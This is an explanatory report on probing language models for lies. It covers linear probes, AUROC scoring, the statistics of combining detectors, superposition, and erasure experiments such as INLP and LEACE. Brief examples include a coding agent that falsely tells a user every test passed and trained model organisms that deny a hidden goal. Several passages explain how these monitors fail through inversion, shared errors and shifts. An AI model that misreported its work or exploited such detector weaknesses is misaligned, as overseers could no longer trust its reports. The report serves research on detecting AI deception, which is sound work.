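# Detecting lies inside language models: many combined signals or one probe direction

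## Probes, lie detection and how a detector is scored

A lie detector for a language model is a program that scores the model's responses, with higher scores indicating stronger signs of dishonesty. Some detectors use only the text. Others use the numbers the model computes internally while producing the text, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers without changing the model.

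The simplest probe measures one thing at one place in the model. More elaborate detectors combine several measurements into one score, because signals too weak to use alone may work better together. Experiments have given mixed results on how much combining them helps.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A large language model (LLM) takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how the model computes these probabilities by refining a representation of each token layer by layer. The representation is a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

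Each layer adds its output to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Information that one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A sign of dishonesty that appears at layer 15 may therefore still be present at layer 20, and probes at the two layers may simply be picking up the same thing twice. (The stream also seems to carry more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.)

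An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each copying information from one token's residual stream into another's. A head handles only a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

In the models discussed here, information flows only forward, from earlier words to later ones. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "The earth is round". The activation over "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the activation over "round" can contain information about all of it. Many probes read the activation over the last word, which is a sensible place to look if the model computes anything about the truth of the statement.

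### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score with the formula

s(h) = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures how far the activation extends along w, which is why w is called the probe direction. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, so it moves the boundary between "honest" and "deceptive" without changing how the probe ranks responses. In this report, a high score always means "deceptive". Papers about truth often use the opposite convention, which changes only the sign.

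One way to find w is logistic regression. It passes the score through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and then adjusts w and b until the labelled training examples get probabilities as close to their labels as possible. The other common way needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the deceptive examples, average those of the honest ones, and subtract:

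w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an honest average of (1, 2) and a deceptive average of (3, 1). Then w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 makes the score zero halfway between the averages. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 6 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is on the deceptive side.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, variation in the unrelated feature affects measurements along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to reduce this interference, which helps on data like the training data but moves w away from the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, so the interference remains.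 Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix adds the tilt. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, the result is the logistic regression direction. The best classifier for a dataset may therefore be a different vector from the best estimate of how the model represents the feature, which matters when someone wants to push the model along w as well as read from it.

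A response has many tokens and so yields many activations at each layer. Pooling reduces them to one. The crudest version keeps a single token and ignores the rest. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer themselves, and have their simpler probes read the end of that answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead averages the activations over all the tokens of the reply. With a linear probe it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the scoring, because

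average of (w·h + b) = w·(average of h) + b

Taking the highest token score has no such shortcut. Averaging can hide one false sentence in a long, otherwise honest reply. Taking the maximum will catch that sentence, but it also lets one noisy token determine the score for the whole response.

### What counts as a lie

People use "lie" loosely for at least three things: a false statement, a statement that a model makes while believing it false, and anything a model says with the intent to mislead. A detector built for one of these may be useless for another.

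Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, distinguish truthfulness, which compares a model's output with the facts, from honesty, which compares it with the model's own beliefs. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is untruthful but honest. If the same model, under pressure to change its answer, gives another date that happens to be right, it is being dishonest because it believes the new date is false, even though the answer is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that what they call a knowing falsehood can be objectively true.

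Intention is distinct from both. A careful selection of true facts can mislead. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" when a prompt asks for an incorrect answer about which country Paris is in. They class this false statement as compliance, and it seems to deceive no one. Role-play is even less clear. A model playing a conspiracy theorist takes on a persona with its own view of what is true, and in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ask whether probes then track the facts or the persona's view.

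"Believes" needs a working definition too, since nobody can look a belief up. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The transcript itself contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model gives one answer in a neutral setting and switches when someone adds pressure or an incentive.
- The model's training could only have succeeded if it took the statement to be true.

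Most datasets label only one of three things (truth, belief or intention) because of the work that labelling takes. Truth is the easiest to label. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made most of their false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a reference table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Belief takes more work because someone has to question the model separately. Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and lying replies, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule takes belief into account, but it also means that every such lie follows an instruction. Intention is the hardest to label, and Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to label it.

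A probe learns whatever the labels track, which may not be truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would be indistinguishable from truth on an ordinary set of true and false statements, including "commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". When von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes, they found that many strongly tracked other properties, such as whether the model was following its instructions or how likely the response was as text. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that a deception dataset has to exclude two related behaviours, hallucination and sycophancy (a model's habit of echoing a user's misconceptions).

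Falsehoods also differ in whether a reader could catch them from the transcript alone. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, as when a coding agent runs a test suite, the output shows two failures, and the agent tells the user that every test passed. An introspective falsehood is a statement the model believes is false, but the transcript alone does not show this. Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example with two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait. Both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one has it, so a reader cannot tell from the text which model is lying and which is being honest.

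Contextual falsehoods are far easier to collect than introspective ones because the label depends on the transcript, not the model. The same examples therefore work for any competent model, without questioning each one separately. This allowed Hollinsworth and colleagues to assemble 163,016 transcripts for their training set, FIBS. False statements of well-known facts are strictly introspective, but they treat them much like contextual falsehoods because practically every model has learned, for example, that Paris is in France.

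### Scoring a detector

The scores below are invented. Two probes each scored the same ten responses, five honest and five deceptive. Probe A was trained on data similar to these responses, and Probe B on a different kind of data.

| | Scores of the honest responses | Scores of the deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Probe B | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 |

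The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one. Five deceptive and five honest responses make 25 pairs. With Probe A, the deceptive response at 0.40 scores above three honest ones, those at 0.60 and 0.70 score above four each, and the top two score above all five. The deceptive response scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

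AUROC does not depend on a single threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. With a threshold of 0.5, Probe A catches four of the five deceptive responses, a recall of 80%, and flags one of the five honest ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Avoiding that one false alarm requires a threshold above 0.80, which lowers recall to 40%.

This is why many studies report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. Most of what a deployed model produces is presumably honest, so even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the real ones. This measure and AUROC can give quite different impressions of the same detectors. In the sabotage tests of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probes and the text-only monitors had similar AUROCs, but the probes had a much clearer lead at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall at a low false-positive rate also needs far more data. With five honest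 responses, the false-positive rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and a 1% rate can't be measured with fewer than a hundred.

Probe B scores the deceptive response higher in 6 of its 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.24. An AUROC well below 0.5 on new data is an inversion, meaning that the probe usually gives honest responses the higher deception scores. An inverted probe still carries information, since reversing Probe B's sign would give an AUROC of 0.76, but a user without labels for the new data can't tell that the sign needs reversing. With the 0.5 threshold that suited Probe A, Probe B would flag three of the honest responses and two of the deceptive ones.

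Real probes have scored below chance when tested on new kinds of statements. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes only to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes looked accurate on simple statements about the meaning of Spanish words, where true sentences also tend to be the probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Negation is enough to produce such a dataset. For example, the model rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Levinstein and Herrmann trained six probes to detect truth itself, using statements without negation. When tested on negated statements, five of the six had below-chance accuracy.

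### Early history

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. Burns, Ye and colleagues first applied probes to truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), without using labels. Their method answers each yes-no question both ways and searches for a direction along which the two answers get confident probabilities that sum to one. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used 6,084 labelled true and false sentences on six topics to train a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, that read the final word at one layer. On topics absent from its training, it averaged 71% accuracy with one model and 83% with another. They also suggested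 combining layers, using every word and letting several classifiers vote. Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that simple true and false statements visibly separate along straight lines in larger models, and that difference-of-means probes generalize about as well as more complex ones. The same month, Zou and colleagues built what was in effect a combined detector. At each token they added up dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers, which ranks tokens exactly as averaging over those layers would. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues used a toy model to show one way such directions could arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling true from false helps to predict the text that follows.

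### One direction or many signals

A lie detector can use one direction at one layer or combine many signals. The deception probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, takes the first approach. "Many signals" can mean signals from different layers, tokens or attention heads, or from probes trained separately on different data.

Evidence for combining one kind of signal does not carry over to the other kinds. Layers are successive states of one running total, so their signals are likely to overlap a good deal. Different tokens cover different parts of a response, and a lie may occupy only some of them. An attention head's output is a narrow contribution to the running total, and a probe can read it before it is added. Separately trained probes may differ even when they read the same layer and token, because their training sets contained different kinds of lies.

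The distinction between one direction and many is less sharp than the names suggest. Adding up linear scores from 20 layers gives w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w₂₀·h₂₀, which is a single linear probe on the 20 activations joined into one long vector. Voting does not reduce to a single linear probe in this way, and neither does a learned classifier that can respond to combinations of signals. The detectors in *Telling FIBS* cover much of this range. One averages up to six linear probes, each from its own layer. Another, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers and has far more parameters than a linear probe. When it beats a linear probe, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the tokens, the layers or the extra capacity made the difference.

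## What statistics predicts when detectors are combined

The simplest way to combine several detectors is to average their scores. This helps because one detector may score a response too high while another scores it too low, so their errors partly cancel. If all the detectors make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't help. In most real cases, detectors share some mistakes but not all, and a short formula gives how much averaging helps.

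### Averaging equally good detectors

Suppose we have k detectors, each rescaled so that its scores for honest responses have a standard deviation of 1, and assume that its scores for deceptive responses do too. Let d, the strength of a detector, be the gap between its average scores for deceptive and honest responses. Let r be the correlation between two detectors' scores within one class, for example among honest responses only. For simplicity, assume that every detector has the same d and every pair has the same r.

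Averaging leaves the gap at d and shrinks the spread. The sum of k scores has a variance made up of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k²:

variance of the average = (k + k(k − 1)r) / k² = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The combined strength is the gap divided by the square root of that variance:

combined strength = d·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If the scores follow bell curves, strength converts directly into AUROC. Subtract a random honest score from a random deceptive one. The difference has a mean equal to the strength and a variance of 2, since both scores vary, so the chance that it is positive is

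AUROC = Φ(strength / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A weak detector with d = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.64. Combining twenty such detectors with independent errors raises the AUROC to 0.94, which would make a useful lie detector. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the combined AUROC is only 0.73, and adding another thousand detectors would barely raise it.

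| Detectors averaged (d = 0.5 each) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The ceiling exists because each detector's noise has two parts, one unique to that detector and one common to all of them. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) splits noise the same way for teams of people watching noisy displays. Averaging more detectors shrinks the unique part but not the common part, which has variance r, so the strength cannot exceed d/√r however many detectors there are.

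Here r is the correlation within a single class, honest or deceptive. Across a mix of both classes, two good detectors correlate because both respond to lying. For example, two detectors with d = 2 and independent errors would correlate at 0.5 on a balanced test set. Using that 0.5 as r in the formula would wrongly suggest that combining them was hardly worthwhile.

Researchers in other fields found the same limit long ago. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and described the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low". In neuroscience, *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* uses an equivalent formula for pooled neurons. Single neurons often detect a faint stimulus about as well as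 the whole visual system does, although pooling many of them should work far better. Shared noise is one explanation, according to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*.

The limit can be severe when language models act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for the 1,000 items came from 100 human annotators per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their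 errors were independent. These judges read text rather than activations, so the 0.39 correlation does not carry over to deception probes. Determining which column of the table applies to probes requires measurements on the probes themselves.

### When many probes amount to one

With linear probes, averaging has another consequence. Suppose k probes all read the same activation h at the same layer. Then

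average of (wᵢ·h + bᵢ) = (average of wᵢ)·h + (average of bᵢ)

Averaging linear probes at one layer produces another linear probe, so twenty averaged probes cannot do anything that one well-chosen direction at that layer could not. The average may still be a better direction than any one of them, because each probe's weights contain errors from its own limited training data and some of those errors cancel. Probes at different layers also combine into a single linear probe if the layers' activations are joined end to end, as with the 20 layers whose scores Zou and colleagues added up.

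Averaging directions can also weaken detection. Suppose one probe detects lies about facts with a strength of 2, and another detects lies about the model's own actions equally well, along a direction at right angles to the first. If the noise is equal in all directions, the averaged probe detects both kinds of lie, but its strength on each is only 1.41 and its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84. Two probes that point in opposite directions cancel out completely. Marks and Tegmark found opposite directions in a model with 13 billion parameters, where statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated into true and false along one direction and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" along its opposite. In a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction.

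If an averaged set of linear probes differs from a single linear probe on the same activations, the difference must come from how the weights were chosen. Training probes separately and then averaging them usually gives different weights from training one probe on everything at once.

A nonlinear step changes what the detector can compute, and even the sigmoid function that turns scores into probabilities is enough. Suppose two probes give one response raw scores of 6 and −2, and give another response 1 and 1. Averaging the raw scores puts the first response ahead, 2 to 1. Converting to probabilities before averaging puts it behind, 0.56 to 0.73, because the sigmoid flattens the extreme score of 6. Taking a vote or the maximum score also breaks the equivalence with a single probe. So does a gate, a function that uses the activation to set each probe's weight. Marks and Tegmark found opposite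 directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A gate could handle both kinds of statement by using a different probe for each, which no fixed direction in the plane of those two opposed signals could do.

### Fitting the weights together

Averaging gives every detector the same weight. The best linear rule, under the same bell-curve assumptions, is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ contains each detector's difference in mean score between deceptive and honest responses, and Σ is the matrix of covariances between the detectors within a class. The same covariance correction turns the difference of means into the logistic regression direction, but here it is applied to detector scores instead of the entries of an activation.

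Sometimes the fitted rule gives weight to a detector that cannot distinguish lies from truth on its own. Suppose detector A has d = 1 and detector B has d = 0, but their noise is correlated at r = 0.8. B might be a probe for how formal the text is, if formality also raises A's score. A alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and averaging the two lowers it to 0.65. The fitted rule subtracts 0.8 times B from A, which removes most of the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.88.

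Brain researchers know this effect well, since they also fit linear classifiers to many noisy channels. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which uses near-infrared light to measure brain activity, warns that channels containing only shared noise can receive strong weights because they help remove that noise from the others. In the brain scans analyzed in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, classifiers trained to recognize faces tended to give more weight to face-selective locations whose noise was more correlated with that of scene-selective ones. The relationship was consistent across participants but very weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.045.

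A large weight is therefore poor evidence that a detector carries information about honesty. Subtracting B also helps only while its noise is correlated with A's. If that correlation disappears on new data, the subtraction only adds noise, and the AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.71, below that of A alone.

When all detectors are equally strong and equally correlated, the best rule is the plain average. Fitting pays off when they differ. Sorkin gives a formula for the ideal combination of m detectors with unequal strengths:

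ideal strength = √( m·s²/(1 − r) + m·d̄²/(1 + (m − 1)r) )

where d̄ is the average strength and s² the variance of the strengths. If all the strengths are equal, s² is zero and the earlier formula returns. Now let ten of the twenty detectors have d = 0.8 and the other ten d = 0.2, still with r = 0.3. Their average strength is still 0.5, so plain averaging still yields 0.73. The ideal weights yield 0.90. They get there by giving the weaker ten negative weights, even though each of those is better than chance, because their main use is to cancel the common noise.

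The s² term keeps growing with m, so a combination of unequal detectors can exceed the limit that applies to equal ones. *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding* (Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues, 2013) describes the same theoretical gain for neurons with diverse responses. But the gain requires accurate weights, and a plain average gets none of it.

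A plain average can be worse than its best member. Adding a weaker detector to one of strength d improves the average only if the weaker detector's strength exceeds (√(2(1 + r)) − 1)·d. It must be at least 41% as strong when r = 0, 61% when r = 0.3, and 90% when r = 0.8. Kohli's judges illustrate the risk, since on a second set of 1,000 items the best judge alone scored 84.2% and the panel of nine scored 77.7%.

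Economists and statisticians have compared fitted weights with equal ones for combining forecasts for more than fifty years, and the fitted weights often do no better. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the record. In 1969 Bates and Granger derived weights from the covariances of the forecasts' errors, a method closely related to the rule above. In principle these weights are at least as good as equal ones, but in practice the simple average has repeatedly matched or beaten them. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle.

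The usual explanation is that Σ is unknown and has to be estimated. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes results in which the estimated weights vary so much that they end up further from the true optimum than equal weights are. Wang and colleagues add that the possible gain is often too small to make up for such errors, although they also cite recent work that disputes how much estimating the weights matters.

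Learned weights do well when there is enough data. In the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 time series, the second-place method learned from the whole collection how to weight nine models. A plain average still came third on the yearly series.

Combining detector scores takes less data than combining the entries of an activation, because there are fewer covariances to estimate. The covariance matrix for 20 scores has 210 distinct values, while the matrix for an activation with 5,000 entries has 12.5 million. This is a reason to work in two stages, training each probe separately and then fitting a small model on their scores, which is called stacking. The second stage needs examples that the probes were not trained on. Otherwise the model will give the most weight to whichever probe best memorized its training data.

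### Votes and single alarms

Detectors can also be combined by taking a majority of their yes-or-no votes instead of averaging their scores. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if each voter is right with the same probability above one half and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a common mistake in applying the theorem, which is to assume that errors are independent because voters don't influence each other. Their errors can still be correlated if they have seen the same misleading evidence. The same can happen with probes, which read the same model and often learn from the same data.

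Voting also discards information, since a score far above the threshold counts no more than one just above it. For example, a detector with d = 0.5 and a threshold halfway between the class averages is right 60% of the time. With 21 such detectors, all independent, the majority vote is right 82% of the time and the averaged score 87%. Averaging about 14 of them would be as accurate as the vote of all 21. But voting protects against a faulty detector that occasionally produces an enormous score.

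The number of votes needed for a positive verdict also matters. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* tested groups of five or seven people who looked for a faint signal in noise. The groups did best with a simple majority and worse when the rule required more agreement, as the theory predicted.

At the other extreme, a system can flag a response when any one detector fires, which is the same as taking the maximum of their scores. False alarms then pile up. If sixteen independent detectors each flag 1% of honest responses, the chance that at least one fires is

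1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Positive correlation reduces this, down to 1% if all sixteen always fire together. To bring the total back to 1% with independent detectors, each may flag only about one honest response in 1,600, which raises its threshold from 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average to 3.23.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many detectors respond to a given lie. The next table compares averaging sixteen independent detectors with flagging a response when any one of them raises an alarm. Thresholds are set so that each system flags 1% of honest responses overall.

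| | Recall with averaging | Recall when any detector can trigger a flag |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen respond weakly (d = 0.5) | 37% | 5% |
| One responds strongly (d = 4), the others not at all | 9% | 78% |

Averaging suits a faint signal that many detectors pick up. The maximum suits a specialist that recognizes one kind of lie while the others notice nothing. The same reasoning applies to taking the highest token score in a long reply, where hundreds of tokens mean hundreds of chances for a false alarm. (Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the total is lower than the formula would give.)

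### Shifts that averaging makes worse

So far we have assumed that new data resemble the training data. Suppose instead that a team sets a detector's threshold to give 1% false positives, then uses it in a new setting where something harmless, such as greater length, raises the score of every honest reply by one standard deviation.

| Detector | False positives before the shift | After the shift |
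|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 9% |
| Average of twenty, r = 0.3 | 1% | 27% |
| Average of twenty, r = 0 | 1% | 98% |

The combination that looked best in testing fails worst when a shift raises all its detectors' scores together. Averaging narrows the spread of honest scores, which allows the threshold to drop from 2.33 units above the honest average for one detector to 0.52 units for twenty independent ones. If every detector's score then rises by one unit, the average also rises by one unit, and nearly every honest response exceeds the lower threshold.

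AUROC may not reveal the problem, because the ranking stays the same if honest and deceptive scores rise by the same amount. A team that can collect honest responses in the new setting then only has to reset the threshold. A jointly fitted rule with some negative weights may also cancel part of the shift, provided the shift resembles the common noise in the training data.

Shifts do much less harm when they differ in sign. If ten of the twenty detectors move up by one standard deviation and ten move down, the average does not move and the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Shifts that vary at random across detectors have an effect in between. Suppose each detector's shift is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected false-positive rate is then 5% for one detector and 1.5% for the average of twenty at r = 0.3. For the average of twenty at r = 0,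 it is also 5%, because averaging shrinks the shifts and the spread of the scores by the same factor.

Inversion is worse than a moved threshold, and here too it matters whether the detectors fail together. If all twenty have d = −0.5 on the new data, each alone has an AUROC of 0.36. Averaging lowers this to 0.27 at r = 0.3 and 0.06 at r = 0. If only five invert, the average still works, though less well, with an AUROC of 0.62 at r = 0.3 and 0.79 at r = 0. A user who picked one of the twenty at random would have a one-in-four chance of getting an inverted detector. Averaging protects against that risk, which is probably the best argument for combining detectors trained on different data.

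One version of the jury theorem covers such shared failures by letting the voters' reliability depend on circumstances common to all of them, some of which mislead most of the group. According to the *Jury Theorems* entry, the reliability of an ever larger majority then approaches the probability that the shared circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral. If the data that all the probes learned from point the wrong way in 20% of settings, even an unlimited number of probes will be wrong in those settings. Averaging also doesn't correct a shared confusion about what to detect. If twenty probes all learned to recognize disobedience instead of dishonesty, their average will still detect disobedience, and do so very accurately.

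### Interference and redundant copies

The way a model stores information adds noise to a probe's score. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to find out when a model uses these extra directions. One network had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active all the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon.

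The pentagon shows what the extra storage costs. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. A probe reading that neighbour gets 0.31 for something that isn't there, and 0.62 if the features on both sides are active. In general, when a probe points along the unit direction wᵢ of feature i, its score is

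xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all other features j

where xⱼ is how strongly feature j is active. The sum is the interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why it can stay small: most features are inactive at any moment, and the overlaps between the active ones can balance out. As a model packs more features into the same space, the overlaps grow, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

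The toy networks remove small amounts of interference with a nonlinear step that sets weak signals to zero. A linear probe has no such step, so the interference stays in its output. How much that matters in a real language model is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings generalize. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If each response activates a different set of a hundred unrelated features at strength 1, their interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16. This hardly affects the detection of a dishonesty feature that is also active at strength 1, but if that feature's strength is only 0.1, the probe's d is 0.64 and its AUROC is 0.67.

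Suppose the model holds four copies of that weak feature, each with its own independent interference. Averaging the four readings doubles d to 1.28 and raises the AUROC to 0.82. This redundancy is the most concrete reason to expect that many signals could beat one direction, since it provides several readings of the same feature, each with different noise. The averaging formula applies unchanged, with r as the share of the interference the copies have in common.

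Whether a combined detector is needed therefore depends on where the copies are. If all four are at the same layer, one probe is enough, because it can point along the sum of their directions and read them all at once. Ordinary training on enough data should find that direction.

Copies at different layers need several readings, but the interference in those readings is probably correlated, because the residual stream carries the unrelated features forward too. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit separate probes for six layers. Suppose a detector averages readings from six layers, each with d = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76 on its own. If r between layers is 0.8, the average has an AUROC of only 0.78. If the layers replace most of the interfering features, so that r is 0.2, the AUROC is 0.89.

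Readings from different tokens may have more independent interference, because different words activate different features. But the topic and style of a reply persist from word to word, so any interference they cause will be present in every reading.

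## Erasure experiments: how many directions carry truth and deception

Researchers test whether a model stores an honesty signal in more than one place by deleting the direction a probe has found and training a new probe on what remains. If the new probe also works, the model seems to have done so. Repeating this has turned up nearly a hundred deception directions in some models, but the count depends heavily on the method of deletion, and another method can bring it down to one. This makes the high count weaker evidence for combining many signals.

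### Deleting one direction at a time

The usual method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and co-workers introduced in 2020 for removing attributes such as gender from text representations. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to separate deceptive activations from honest ones. Its weights give a direction w.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w.
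3. Train a new probe on the altered activations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

The second step uses the formula

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

With w = (2, −1) and the activation h = (3, 2), w·h is 4 and w·w is 5, so the step subtracts 0.8 × (2, −1) and leaves (1.4, 2.8). The dot product of w with this vector, and with every other altered activation, is zero, so the old probe now gives them all the same score. The vectors with a zero dot product form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. Each round removes one dimension from the data, and each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

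*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied INLP to deception in six Qwen 2.5 models. Four were ordinary instruction-following models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and extra training in reasoning. The researchers took questions on subjects such as marketing, nutrition and philosophy from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and cut each question down to two options. They then had the model write a short, confident argument for one of the options, and counted the argument as deceptive if that option was wrong.

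The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation. In early layers they were right about half the time, which is chance. Accuracy peaked roughly two-thirds of the way through each model and then fell slightly. The peak was under 70% in the smallest models but reached about 80% in the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 90% in the larger DeepSeek model.

INLP took about 20 rounds to reduce accuracy to chance in the 3-billion-parameter model. It took nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter model and the larger DeepSeek model. Boxo and colleagues conclude that language models have many directions related to deception and expect to find more of them in more capable models.

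The arguments are a rough proxy for lies. The prompt assigned the model an option to defend and allowed it to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy, so the model was following instructions when it argued for a wrong answer. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this setup may not capture true deception.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* applied the same procedure to Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. On one test set, in which the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, the AUROC was 0.82 with projection and 0.84 with plain logistic regression. The paper interprets this to mean that many directions share the signal and projection removes only some of them.

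### One removal can erase two copies

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations.

One half of the proof assumes that both classes have the same average activation μ. Any linear score w·h + b then has the same average, w·μ + b, in both classes. Probes normally train on a convex loss, so replacing the scores in each class with their average never increases the loss. A constant score therefore does at least as well as any linear probe.

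For the other half, suppose that the averages differ, and start from the best constant guess. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to w is then

p(1 − p)(μ(honest) − μ(deceptive))

where p is the share of deceptive examples. This isn't zero, so a small step from w = 0 towards μ(deceptive) − μ(honest) lowers the loss, and the resulting probe beats the guess.

With two classes, the average activations differ by a single vector, Δμ = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest). Removing that direction makes the averages equal. Every linear probe trained on the altered data then performs at chance, no matter how many times the original activations encoded the label.

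Suppose a model writes the label into both coordinates of a two-number activation, as +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest, and each coordinate has its own noise. One deceptive response lands at (1.3, 0.9) and one honest response at (−0.9, −1.3). The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so Δμ points along (1, 1), and removing it subtracts the mean of the two coordinates from each of them. That mean is 1.1 for the deceptive response and −1.1 for the honest one, so both responses become (0.2, −0.2). INLP would find only one direction, even though the model stored the label twice.

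INLP can also count too many directions. For example, an activation's two coordinates might be the earlier pair of detectors, where A has a strength of 1, B has a strength of 0, and their noise correlates at 0.8. Only A contains the label. Logistic regression settles on the direction (1, −0.8), because subtracting B cancels much of A's noise. INLP removes that direction and leaves the perpendicular one, (0.8, 1). The classes still differ along it, and a new probe gets an AUROC of 0.63. INLP therefore counts two directions, although only one coordinate contains the label. Removing Δμ, which is (1, 0), would have left only B, which can't separate the classes on its own.

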